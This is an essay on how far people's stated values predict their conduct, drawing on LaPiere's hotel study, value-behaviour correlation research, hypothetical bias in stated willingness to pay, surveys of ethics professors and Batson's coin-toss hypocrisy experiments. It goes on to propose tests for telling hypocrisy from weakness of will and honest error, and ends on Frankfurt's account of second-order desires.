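Some groups publish a list of their values, which can agree with what their members say. For example, Bardi and colleagues cite research by Schwartz and Ros in which the differences between the values in the American Declaration of Independence and those in the French revolutionary motto matched the differences between the values of American and West European teachers.

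Companies provide a harder test, because researchers can compare the values a company lists with its performance and its employees' opinions of it. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2015), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, examined the websites of large American companies in the S&P 500 share index. About 85% had a section on corporate culture. The most common value was innovation, which 80% of them mentioned, followed by integrity and respect at 70%. The researchers found no relationship between whether a company advertised a value and how well it performed.

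The economists then used a survey that asked employees at a wider group of companies whether managers' actions matched their words, and whether managers were honest and ethical in business. Companies where employees said yes tended to be more productive and profitable. This doesn't prove that integrity causes success, since people may think better of their managers when business is going well.

The advertised values predicted so little partly because most companies advertise the same ones. If honest and dishonest companies are equally likely to put "integrity" on their websites, the word has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of honesty. A specific promise that customers could check, such as a refund within a week for any overcharge, would be more informative. Lists of advertised values are better evidence of what companies think customers and job applicants admire.

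## How well stated values predict conduct

Individuals differ more than companies do in the values they claim, so their claims have a better chance of predicting what they do.

People's claims can fail to match their conduct in two ways. People may do more or less of something than they say, or the people who claim to do the most may not be the ones who do the most. If everyone in an office overstates their charitable giving by a fifth, every claim is false, but the claims still rank the staff correctly by how much they give.

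### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

In the early 1930s the American sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, and he expected many hotels and restaurants to turn them away, but only one of the 251 they visited did. About six months later he wrote to each business, asking whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

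LaPiere wrote to the places after he visited them, though some later accounts reverse the order. The actual order makes the result stranger, because at least 117 of the places that said no had already served the couple. Missing replies can't explain the discrepancy. About half the places never replied, but even if all of those would have said yes, 47% of the total would have refused Chinese guests in writing, compared with 0.4% in person.

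But the two figures may not describe the same people. The owner may have answered the letter, for example, while a clerk had given the couple their room. The letter also asked about a whole category of people, which makes it easy to imagine a stereotype, while the clerk met two particular travellers. LaPiere was travelling with them, so a clerk who refused them risked a scene with a white customer.

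Psychologists often cite LaPiere's study as evidence that attitudes don't guide behaviour. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, call this a misreading. On their account, a true attitude is a tendency to act in a certain way, and LaPiere's point was that questionnaires fail to measure it. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes LaPiere's complaint that social attitudes are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation".

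This seems to undervalue the letters as evidence. A hotelier who despised Chinese people but hated arguments in his lobby would have served the couple and then written what he thought. A Chinese family who wrote ahead for a room might have received the same refusal, and that letter would have been the hotel's conduct toward them. The letters were worse than the behaviour, whereas social desirability bias usually makes people's words look better than what they do.

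LaPiere's figures also can't show whether the replies predicted which hotels would refuse, because almost no hotel refused. In *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study*, Firmin (2010) considers LaPiere's study impossible to repeat today.

### Correlations between values and behaviour

To test whether people who hold a value more strongly act on it more, Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared how highly people rated each of Schwartz's ten values with how often they did everyday behaviours that the researchers expected to express it. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviours. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

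Benevolence, the value behind "my family comes first", is in the last group. One likely explanation is that friends and relatives expect kindness from everyone, including people who don't care much about it, whereas nobody is expected to take up skydiving. If nearly all parents collect a sick child from school, you can't tell from this which parents are most devoted.

Later studies used the 19-value version of the theory. Skimina and colleagues report that Schwartz and Butenko found that behaviours form largely the same circle as the values they express. Schwartz and other colleagues then found that values on one side of the circle encourage a behaviour while those on the opposite side discourage it. Two women may care equally about poverty, but the one who cares less about getting rich will probably collect more clothes for needy families. A reader who knows only how highly a writer rates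 one value therefore lacks some of the information needed to predict her behaviour.

Some of the behaviours in these studies nearly restate the value. Skimina and colleagues list "Do risky things for the thrill of it" for stimulation and "Learn something just for the joy of learning" for self-direction. Both descriptions include the motive, so someone who took the same risks to pay off a debt should answer no to the first. A correlation with stimulation is therefore partly built into the question.

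Correlations are lower for more concrete acts. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) reviewed studies relating general moral values to specific moral behaviour and found that even the statistically significant correlations did not exceed 0.2 to 0.3. Values therefore explained at most 4 to 9% of the variation in behaviour. The true figure may be lower, since researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no correlation.

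The weak link between stated values and conduct is not unusual in psychology. Skimina and colleagues cite a study that compared personality traits with 200 everyday behaviours. The ten behaviours most closely related to each trait had an average correlation with it of between 0.18 and 0.36, depending on the trait.

Van den Berg and colleagues then ran three studies in the Netherlands. General moral values were poor predictors of volunteering and unpaid care for others, compliance with COVID-19 rules, and eating chicken and meat substitutes. Values specific to the behaviour, such as views on animal welfare in the case of meat, did somewhat better.

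Eating chicken is an awkward test of moral values in general. Someone who gives up beef for the sake of the climate may eat more chicken instead, and would then look less moral on this measure. But this supports the researchers' broader point, because a general value doesn't determine one course of action. They give the example of two people driving their mothers to hospital in an emergency. One speeds because she cares about her mother, while the other keeps to the speed limit out of care for everyone else on the road.

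An average correlation can also hide a stronger relationship among people who care strongly about a value. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, estimated the correlation at different levels of importance and found that it rose as people rated a value more highly. Whether someone finds adventure unimportant or very unimportant should make little difference to how often they seek it. A value that a writer holds passionately may therefore predict her conduct better than the average correlation suggests.

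Larger datasets mostly confirm the direction of these relationships. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (2024) covers 176,216 people in 78 countries and finds that people who focus more on others generally report more helping and less theft and violence, though its measures mix behaviour with attitudes to it. A meta-analysis, *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, finds both similarities and differences between the values associated with helpful and harmful conduct, so knowing which values are linked to helping is not enough to work out which are linked to harm.

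### Self-reports and observed behaviour

Most of this research relies on people's own accounts of what they do. A woman who thinks of herself as generous will tend to rate benevolence highly and to remember the times she helped. Her stated values and reported conduct will agree even if she helps no more than her neighbours, because both reflect her picture of herself. Van den Berg and colleagues note that the risk of this kind of false agreement is greatest with vague questions. People responding to "I try to help others" are describing themselves, while those responding to "donated to charity" are reporting whether they did a specific thing.

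Asking people about what they are doing or have just done reduces errors of memory. Skimina and colleagues contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week, asking what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important various values had been to them during it. They found sensible links between the 9,416 reported activities and the values, but the method still relies entirely on people's own accounts of what they did.

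Stated values predict behaviour less well when someone else records the behaviour than when people report it themselves. *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* describes the link between values and behaviour that isn't self-reported as weak or even non-existent. Part of the gap probably arises because a person's self-image shapes both their stated values and their reports of their own behaviour, which can exaggerate the link. But a stranger who watches a man for an hour won't see him phone his mother on Sunday, so observing only a few acts can also underestimate it.

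### One act and many

The number of acts matters because many things besides values affect each one. For example, two passengers might take the same bus every day. One values helping strangers and gives up her seat 30% of the times someone needs it. The other doesn't value this and gives up his 20% of the time. These figures are invented, but the small difference between them is realistic.

On one occasion each, there is a 24% chance that only she gives up her seat, a 14% chance that only he does, and a 62% chance that they do the same, so her value hardly helps us predict what will happen. Over 100 occasions each, there is about a 94% chance that she gives up her seat more often than he does. Either of them may be tired or carrying a heavy bag on a given day, but these effects largely cancel out over many occasions.

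Averaging only removes influences that change from one occasion to the next. If the first passenger has a bad knee, she may stay in her seat all year despite her values. The general formula for the correlation between a value and the average of *n* acts is

r ÷ √(c + (1 − c)/n)

where r is the correlation between the value and a single act, and c is the correlation between any two acts by the same person. The table uses r = 0.2. In the middle column, the value is the only lasting difference between people, which makes c equal to r², or 0.04. In the last column, health, habit and other lasting differences raise c to 0.16.

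| Number of acts | Only the value lasts | Other differences last too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

In the last column, no number of acts could raise the correlation above 0.5. This may be why averaging did not help in the Dutch study of chicken. Participants reported on how many of the past 28 days they had eaten chicken, a measure that already combines many meals. But the same tastes, budget and household cook probably affected most of those meals. A better test of whether someone cares about animals would combine different kinds of acts, such as what they eat, which charities they support and how they treat a neighbour's dog, because a single circumstance, such as who cooks at home, is unlikely to affect all of them.

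### What people say they would pay

Economists can use money to compare what people say with what they do. They ask some people what they would pay for something, ask others to actually pay, and call the difference between the amounts hypothetical bias.

People overstate what they would pay for consumer goods by a fairly small amount. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found an average overstatement of 21%. At that rate, someone who would really pay £10 for an umbrella says about £12. The bias was larger for more expensive products. It was also larger when researchers used indirect methods, such as inferring a price from people's choices between imaginary products, than when they simply asked people what they would pay, although many marketing researchers had assumed that indirect methods were less biased.

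Other reviews find a much larger gap. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* analyses 462 observations from 87 contingent valuation studies. These studies ask people what they would pay for something under imagined conditions, often because it has no market price, as with saving a pond full of newts. People overstated what they would pay by a factor of two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviews 159 comparisons and finds that people overstated by an average factor of 3.2.

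Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the goods studied. People have bought umbrellas and know roughly what they cost, but few have bought a pond. A single extreme result can also shift an average of ratios a lot. If nine studies find no bias and a tenth finds that people overstate by a factor of 20, the average ratio is 2.9.

None of these averages shows whether hypothetical answers rank people correctly. If everyone doubles the true figure, someone who offers £30 for the pond still cares more about it, or at least has more money to spare, than someone who offers £10. But if only some people exaggerate, the ranking will be wrong as well as the amounts.

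When people pay less than they said they would, the payment is not always the truer measure of what the pond means to them. A woman who says she would give £30 and then gives £15 may not have considered what else the money could buy until she had to pay. In that case, the payment is the better guide. But she may also have given less because she expected her neighbours to cover the rest, and her payment would then understate how much she cares.

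### Ethics professors

Ethics professors are an interesting test case because they think about moral standards for a living. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed 198 of them, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The questions covered eight subjects, including voting, charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these subjects, the researchers also checked behaviour directly, for example by sending the professors emails that appeared to come from students to see who replied.

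The ethicists held stricter views on some subjects but did not behave clearly better on any. Sixty percent of the ethicists considered regularly eating mammals morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors.

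The 37% of ethicists who ate meat could all belong to the 40% who saw nothing wrong with it, so these figures don't prove that many ethicists ate meat they condemned. The comparison between groups is more informative, because ethicists disapproved of eating meat more often than other philosophers did but didn't eat it noticeably less. Of the groups compared, ethicists showed the closest relationship between views and conduct on voting and the weakest on charity.

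Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most subjects, but this time vegetarianism was an exception. They held stricter views about meat and reported acting on them.

An ethicist may hold her opinion about meat partly because of an argument she has studied, and such an opinion may affect her conduct less than a standard she grew up with. If so, we should expect the gap between opinion and conduct to be wider for professional ethicists than for people who formed their views on meat by keeping pigs. The surveys can't settle this because they didn't record how the professors came to their beliefs.

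### Conduct as evidence of values

So far, conduct has served as the test of what people say. But if a value often fails to affect what someone does, their conduct is also an unreliable guide to their values.

Van den Berg and colleagues describe four stages between a general value and an act. A shopper who cares about hens first has to notice that this value is relevant, and she may not think of hens when she buys mayonnaise. She then has to judge which product is best for hens, and she may wrongly believe that cages protect them. Third, she has to decide to act on that judgement even though her children want the cheaper brand. Finally, she has to carry out her decision, which she can't do if the shop has sold out. If she had a 70% chance of getting through each stage, she would buy the right product only 24% of the time. They add that people don't always go through the stages in order,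 and may adjust their moral judgement afterwards to fit what they did.

*The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values* lists money, time, institutions and limited options among the things that keep people from acting on their values. Habit is another, since someone who has bought the same eggs for thirty years may not have thought about the choice since the first purchase.

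A person's conduct can also match a value they don't hold. A man who dislikes the taste of chicken eats none during the 28 days, just as a vegetarian does.

To infer values from an act, we therefore need a likelihood ratio, just as we do for a sentence. The table gives made-up probabilities that two kinds of shopper will buy cage-free eggs.

| Price of uncaged eggs | Shoppers who care | Shoppers who don't | Ratio if they buy | Ratio if they don't |
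|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same as caged | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Three times as much | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.63 |

Buying the expensive eggs is strong evidence that a shopper cares about hens, because few others would pay so much. Not buying them is weak evidence that she doesn't care, because most people who care don't buy them either. When the eggs cost only a few pence more, buying them shows little, but refusing to is fairly good evidence of indifference. Similarly, when an audience is hostile, stating a view is strong evidence that someone holds it, while silence is weak evidence that they don't.

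Behaviour can also change what people value. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* (2025), which uses teachers' ratings of children's behaviour, finds that the relationship runs in both directions. If a boy comes to value kindness because his teacher made him share, that sharing is not evidence that he already valued kindness.

### The case for trusting choices

Someone who accepts all of this could still make a strong case for trusting choices over words. People can say they care about hens, children, the climate and the poor without giving anything up or ranking them. Moral questionnaires allow this too, as van den Berg and colleagues point out, because people can rate every value as equally important. A shopper with £20 has to prioritize. She also makes thousands of choices for every sentence she writes about her values, and nobody is watching most of those choices.

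This argument also exposes a weakness in the list of obstacles, since habit, ignorance and cost can excuse almost anything. If a man passes the cage-free eggs every week for ten years, can easily afford them, knows how caged hens live and never buys them, it is hard to see what his claim to care about hens means. A reader who always finds another excuse for him makes the claim impossible to disprove.

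The argument seems right for a case like this one. The man's choices are good evidence because he made them often, was informed and could afford them, so they should outweigh a sentence in a letter. But his choices alone would not have been enough, because his shopping receipts don't show what he believed or could afford. People also make many choices in front of others, as LaPiere's clerks did.

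Relying on people's choices rather than their stated values doesn't settle which choices to rely on when they conflict. Suppose a woman buys eggs from caged hens but votes to ban cages, and makes both choices in private. Her shopping might show that she doesn't care about hens, or her vote might show that she does but sees no point in paying more while everyone else buys the cheap eggs. An observer who refuses to consider what she says has no good way to decide between these explanations.

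Testing people's excuses is better than ignoring them, even if we worry that people can always find another one. A shopper might say she cares about hens but buy caged eggs. If she blames the price, she should switch when a sale makes the prices equal. If she says she didn't know how the hens live, she should switch after she finds out. If she keeps buying caged eggs after both, those excuses no longer explain her choice, and it becomes much stronger evidence against her claim to care.

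## Telling hypocrisy from weakness and from honest error

People often call someone a hypocrite when their conduct doesn't match the standards they profess. The person may be pretending to hold those standards, but they may also hold them sincerely and either give in to temptation or not realise that their conduct breaks them.

### Three accounts of hypocrisy

Suppose Martin writes to his local newspaper that parents who drive their children to school are poisoning other people's children and ought to be ashamed. He lives half a mile from the school and drives his daughter there most mornings.

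*Hypocrisy*, a short reference article by Ruby and Multicore, defines a hypocrite formally as someone who claims motives, morals or standards that they do not have, and informally as anyone who fails to live up to the standards they espouse, whether or not they espouse them sincerely. A further account concerns blame. Shea's *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced* includes disregard for other people's equal standing among the faults that philosophers find in hypocrites. Each account implies something different about Martin's values.

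| Account | What makes Martin a hypocrite | What this implies about his values |
|---|---|---|
| Pretended commitment | He condemns driving to look public-spirited | He doesn't care about clean air as he claims to |
| Failure to meet a professed standard | He drives after saying that parents shouldn't | Nothing yet, since sincere people fail too |
| Blaming others for what one does oneself | He shames other drivers and excuses himself | He may care about clean air, but he doesn't hold himself to the rule he applies to others |

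Blaming others in this way seems to be common. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, 61 people chose between earning more money and causing fewer electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. At least a week later, they rated how much someone else deserved blame for choosing the money at a stranger's expense. Many blamed others for choices like their own. This measure doesn't show whether they blamed themselves just as much, in which case they would not be applying a double standard.

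The pretended-commitment account is the most useful for inferring values because it counts people as hypocrites only if they lack the commitment they profess. From here on, "hypocrisy" has that meaning unless a source uses it more loosely.

Bartel (2019), in *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia*, argues that everything people ordinarily call hypocrisy is either deception or akrasia (weakness of will). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes the weak-willed person as acting freely and intentionally against their own judgement of what is best overall. Bartel's example is a gambler who sincerely thinks gambling is wrong, campaigns for stricter laws and occasionally places a bet. Hiding his betting wouldn't prove him insincere, because he may be ashamed. If he admits to it publicly as a warning to others, he deceives nobody but still breaks his own standard.

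A person can also be a hypocrite without breaking the standard they profess. Bartel imagines someone who claims a duty to give money to every homeless person they meet, but lives in a rich town where they never meet one. If they would refuse when asked, they are a hypocrite, though nothing in their conduct shows it.

Honest error differs from both hypocrisy and weakness. Bartel describes a person who thinks drinking is wrong but accidentally orders wine from a menu in a language they can't read. Similarly, Martin may believe that his new car gives off nothing harmful. He may also sincerely think the rule has exceptions, such as driving his daughter when she has a broken ankle.

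### The coin experiments

The best-known experiments on hypocrisy come from the psychologist Daniel Batson. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports three small studies in which 80 female students in total had to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes the procedure. One task was easy and could earn a raffle ticket for a chance to win $30, while the other was dull and earned nothing. Each student decided alone, and the other participant would not know that anyone had made a choice.

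When the researchers didn't mention morality, 16 of 20 students took the better task. In a later version, the researchers told students that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance, and gave them a coin they could toss. Ten of 20 students tossed it, and nine of those ten took the better task. The chance of a fair coin favouring at least nine of ten students is about 1%, so some of them almost certainly lost the toss and took the better task anyway.

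Sie reports that 90% of the students who did not toss the coin also took the better task. But students who took the better task after a toss rated the morality of their choice at 7.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, while those who hadn't tossed rated theirs at 3.6.

Batson's explanation is that many students wanted to appear fair and still get the better task. This would explain why some tossed the coin and then ignored the result. Someone indifferent to fairness had no reason to toss it, and someone who wanted to be fair would have accepted the result. When the researchers said that the other participant would learn how the tasks had been assigned, 80% of students tossed the coin, but the division of tasks stayed about the same.

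In the original version, though, the students were alone, so it is unclear whom they were trying to impress. *Moral Hypocrisy* (Batson and colleagues, 1999) tested whether they were deceiving themselves, perhaps by tossing the coin without deciding what each side meant and then reading the result in their own favour. The researchers labelled the sides to show who would get the better task, but the students still favoured themselves.

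Next, they hung a mirror in the room, because earlier research had found that seeing oneself reduces cheating. With the mirror, the students who tossed the coin divided the tasks fairly. The researchers concluded that the students without a mirror had avoided comparing what they did with what they thought was right.

When nobody had mentioned fairness beforehand, the mirror instead led students to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour, and some said the most moral choice was to give themselves the better task.

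A mirror doesn't add an audience, although it may make some people feel watched. If the students had cared only about what others thought of them, the mirror should have made little difference. They apparently also wanted to think of themselves as fair, which would be hard to explain if fairness meant nothing to them.

### Other explanations of the coin results

Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy*, tested whether the students had forgotten about fairness by the time the coin landed, and found no support for this. To check whether the high ratings came only from students who had won the toss honestly, the researchers also secretly watched the tosses through a small opening in a covered window, as Sie explains. Students who cheated rated their choice at 5.6, compared with 3.9 for those who took the better task without tossing the coin. Tossing the coin seems to have improved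 the cheaters' opinion of themselves even though they ignored the result.

Weakness of will is harder to rule out. A student may toss the coin intending to obey it, see that she has lost, and give in. Batson and Thompson (2001), in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, call this overpowered integrity and report evidence of both it and hypocrisy. Sie reports that when the researchers added serious consequences such as electric shocks, only 30% of participants tossed the coin. Someone who wanted only to look fair could still have tossed it and ignored the result. The drop therefore suggests that some people openly gave up on fairness when the consequences for themselves became too serious.

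One way to tell hypocrisy from weakness is to offer a coin toss that nobody can cheat on. A person who means to obey the coin loses nothing by this, and a person who knows she is weak should prefer it. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three studies, with 256 participants in total, that used the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. In the third study, people were willing to let an apparently fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result, as we would expect if they never intended to accept a loss.

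The study concludes that hypocrites do not deceive themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the effect of the mirror. The two findings may be true of different people, or a person may plan to leave themselves a way out and then avoid thinking about having used it.

Sie offers a more generous explanation, that taking the better task may not have been wrong. Sie thinks that if you kneel to help a stranger pick up her groceries and spot an expensive bracelet just before another helper arrives, you have no duty to toss a coin with him for it. Similarly, the student asked to divide the tasks was lucky enough to get there first. By talking about fairness, the researchers may have persuaded students to endorse a principle that they wouldn't and needn't follow in ordinary life. On this view, people care so much about being moral that the word "moral" can confuse them about what they ought to do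 and why they do it.

This seems to explain well why some students took the better task without tossing the coin and then gave themselves low marks. It explains less well why others tossed the coin and went against the result, since they could have taken the better task without tossing.

The original groups were small, and the key result rests on ten students. Researchers still use versions of the design. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025), with 211 students, replaced the coin with a computerised draw between maths problems and a picture-matching game, which always gave the student the maths problems. Anyone who used the draw and then reported choosing the game must have overruled it. With an unobserved coin, researchers can tell that some members of a group cheated, but not which ones.

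### Condemnation as a false signal

Martin claimed to care about clean air and also condemned other parents. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people treat condemnation as a signal that the speaker behaves well, and dislike hypocrites because that signal is false.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies. In the first, 619 people read about a runner taking drugs, a student cheating in an exam, an employee missing a deadline and a hiker having an affair. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the bad behaviour, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that".

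The third study compared hypocrites with liars. Participants thought worse of a character who condemned illegal music downloading but did it anyway than of one who denied doing it but did it anyway. The fourth described "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and condemned nobody. The last study tested whether participants were just rewarding frankness. Admitting to an unrelated but equally serious offence did not help, presumably because the hypocrite's condemnation still gave a false signal about his own conduct.

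The results suggest that Martin could have escaped the extra dislike by adding "and I'm as bad as anyone" to his letter. But admitting to a looser standard can lose someone more trust than breaking a strict one. *On being honest about dishonesty* reports six studies with 3,545 people, in which those who said lying is sometimes acceptable, and lied, lost more trust than those who said it is never acceptable but lied anyway. Participants took the absolute statement as a better sign of future honesty. The honest hypocrite differs from the person with the looser standard because he still endorses the strict one and admits only that he breaks it.

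False signalling may not explain everything that people call hypocrisy. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* gives the example of a tobacco executive who secretly donates to the fight against smoking. Her donation is secret, so it misleads nobody. The paper proposes that people object to her feeling more virtuous than she deserves.

These studies measure what observers believe about condemnation, not whether people who condemn an act do it less. If readers trust condemnation more than a plain denial, a hypocrite has more reason to condemn. An admission of failure is better evidence of sincerity, because the writer gives up the reputation that the condemnation would have earned. The admission is weaker evidence if everyone already knows about the failure, since the writer then has little to lose.

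### Are ideals mostly for display?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of human life resembles the coin toss. In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, he compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, which invents high-minded reasons for decisions made for profit. For example, people say they chose their profession to help others when prestige and income explain the choice better. The department has some influence because it can warn the boss that a decision will look bad, so people make real sacrifices when their image matters enough to them.

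Hanson had similarly argued in *The End of Hypocrisy?* (2003) that most people profess high ideals but follow them mainly because of social pressure. He thinks they usually deceive themselves well enough not to notice the conflict. Statman argues in *Hypocrisy and self-deception* (1997) that the best way for a hypocrite to deceive others consistently is to believe the deception himself. If so, we should expect such self-deception, and deliberate hypocrites like the ones in novels should be rare.

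The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a reply to Hanson. He accepted that the causes of his actions might differ from what he believed, but added, "None of that means my ideals are not what I chose them to be." He took this possible mismatch to mean that he had to work at enforcing his ideals. His essay *Self-deception: Hypocrisy or Akrasia?* (2007) applies the same idea to other people. If the part of a person that speaks wants to become more rational, we can side with that part even when akrasia, or weakness of will, makes the person act differently. Yudkowsky calls it controversial to identify someone's real self with their impulses rather than their reasoning and words. If the impulses were the real self, he points out, we ought to call akrasia strength of will.

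Other gaps between what people say and what they do come from ignorance, not hypocrisy or weakness. A father in 1930 who wrote that his baby came first but smoked beside the cot probably meant what he wrote, since few people knew then that the smoke was harmful. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation when the better choice is well known and cheap, as it was for the man who walked past the cage-free eggs every week for ten years.

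Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree about most of what people do. Hanson suggests that people tend to vote for their ideals because a single vote has almost no other personal consequences. The woman who votes to ban cages but buys eggs from caged hens could therefore be protecting her self-image, or expressing a sincere value that is too weak to make her pay more for cage-free eggs.

They disagree partly about which part of a person counts as holding the values. Any answer rests on a normative assumption, so more observations of her shopping won't settle it. In *Hypocrisy*, Kurzban doubts that a single self is behind both words and deeds, because the brain consists of specialised systems. If he is right, there may be no single answer to whether Martin really cares about clean air.

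Another part of the disagreement can be tested. If people follow their ideals mainly because of social pressure, they should rarely make sacrifices for them that nobody else will discover. Hanson's examples of professions and marriages don't test this, because the people around them can see those choices.

### Common failings and unusual ones

Without a special test, a reader can still ask how often sincere people fail in the same way. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this point in *You Don't Believe You!*, which distinguishes two kinds of hypocrisy in the loose sense. Normative hypocrisy is conduct that conflicts with a person's own moral view, such as eating meat while saying everyone has a duty to be vegan. Positive hypocrisy is conduct that conflicts with a person's own claim of fact, such as eating meat while saying vegan food is always tastier, cheaper and healthier.

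Caplan thinks we can learn little from a single case of normative hypocrisy, since ordinary people have low integrity and many chances to fall short. But if someone who has kept demanding principles for years breaks one particular rule, we have more reason to doubt that they believe in that rule.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a reader initially thinks a writer is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about a rule, and suppose 95% of insincere people break it.

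| Type of person | Sincere people who break the rule | Probability that a rule-breaker is insincere |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.54 |
| Unusually scrupulous | 10% | 0.90 |

When ordinary people break the rule, it hardly makes them more likely to be insincere, because most sincere people break it too. If most parents who sincerely worry about fumes still drive to school, Martin's driving is weak evidence that he was pretending to worry.

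Caplan does not extend this leniency to people's claims about their own priorities. He counts "Religion is the most important thing in my life" as a factual claim, so someone who says it but never goes to church or otherwise spends time on their faith probably doesn't believe it. By the same reasoning, a father's long hours at work would be strong evidence against his claim that his family comes first, unless he worked them for his family.

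This seems too quick. Another of Caplan's examples is the severe alcoholic who says he would never do anything to hurt his family. He may know that he has hurt them and mean that he is determined not to, in which case his failure is weakness of will. Caplan would probably disagree. In a passage quoted in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, he says that much talk of self-control problems reflects social desirability bias and not real inner conflict. But the man's drinking isn't enough to establish that, because weakness of will and social desirability bias both predict it.

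### Four tests

To separate these explanations, we need situations where they predict different behaviour. Hypocrisy depends on an audience, weakness of will on temptation, and honest error on a false belief, so we can remove each in turn and see whether the person's conduct changes. We can also offer the person a way to bind himself in advance, since accepting means giving up the chance to fail. The table applies these tests to Martin.

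| Test | If he is a hypocrite | If he is weak-willed | If he is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| His daughter has an early swimming lesson, when nobody is at the school gate | He drives, though he may walk when other parents are watching | He sometimes walks, and drives when he is tired or late | He drives at any hour and doesn't hide it |
| The school opens a path that makes the walk much shorter | He walks only if others will notice | He walks much more often | He still sees no reason to walk |
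| The school privately offers to cancel his parking permit for a term | He finds a reason to keep it | He accepts, if he knows he will be tempted | He keeps it, because he thinks his car is harmless |
| Someone privately shows him how much his car pollutes | He disputes the figures or finds an exception for himself | He agrees, having known already, and struggles as before | He is surprised and starts walking |

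Walking only on busy mornings doesn't prove that Martin is a hypocrite. A weak-willed man may also behave better when others are watching, because embarrassment helps him resist temptation. Walking unseen in the rain is more informative, because it does nothing for his reputation. He might still be doing it for exercise, which we could check by seeing whether he also walks to the shops.

The shorter path works as a test only if using it earns him no credit. A hypocrite would probably use a path that passed the other parents, because it would be an easy way to look good. The test also fails if the path makes walking quicker than driving, because then even someone who didn't care about the air would use it.

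The offer to cancel the permit is like the coin that nobody can fudge. Suppose half of weak-willed parents would accept it and only 5% of hypocrites would. If Martin accepts, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of weakness over hypocrisy. If he refuses, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, which is only mild evidence of hypocrisy. Many weak-willed people would refuse because they expect to do better next week, and others because they might need the car in an emergency.

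The best test for honest error is to correct the person and see whether they change, but habits are hard to change even after a person learns that they are harmful. If Martin keeps driving after he is corrected, he may have gone from mistaken to weak-willed. It would be a worse sign if he changed his standard instead. The students who saw a mirror but had heard nothing about fairness adjusted their standards to suit themselves, and Martin might likewise decide that short journeys don't count. He might also have a good reason for the exception, so we could ask whether he would accept the same reason from a neighbour.

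A reader who has only Martin's writing can't run these tests, but his papers may record similar situations. A diary entry that reads "gave up the permit, haven't told anyone" would be evidence that he was sincere, especially if the school's records confirmed it. His later letters might show whether he corrected a mistake after somebody pointed it out. A single letter to the newspaper usually contains none of this. Bartel notes that outsiders who discover that someone's actions don't match their words find it hard to tell whether the person is deceitful or weak-willed.

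The tests are least useful if Martin mainly wants to think well of himself. He would then be his own audience, so he might walk in the rain even when nobody else could see him, just as a man who cared about the air would. The coin experiments suggest that he would act differently from that man when he could avoid thinking about what he was doing, perhaps on a morning when he was already late, with the car keys in his hand.

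## Ideals that people hold but do not yet live by

If Martin is weak-willed, he sincerely believes that he shouldn't drive his daughter to school but does it anyway. This explanation assumes that a standard can be one of his values even though he usually breaks it. Philosophers disagree about what would make it one of his values.

On New Year's Day, Ruth writes in her notebook, "I want to be someone who picks up a novel in the evening, not her phone." By the end of March she has bought four novels and finished one, and she still spends most evenings on her phone. That doesn't make the sentence false, because she was writing about the person she wanted to become. If she endorses reading and is trying to do more of it, the sentence expresses an aspirational preference. But she may have written it only because her friends were making resolutions.

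### Frankfurt on wanting to have a desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt analysed wishes like Ruth's in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson, *Free Will*, 1982). Her wish is a second-order desire because it is about a first-order desire, which is a desire to do something, such as read or look at a phone. Frankfurt calls the first-order desire that moves a person to act their "will", so on most evenings Ruth's will is her desire to look at her phone.

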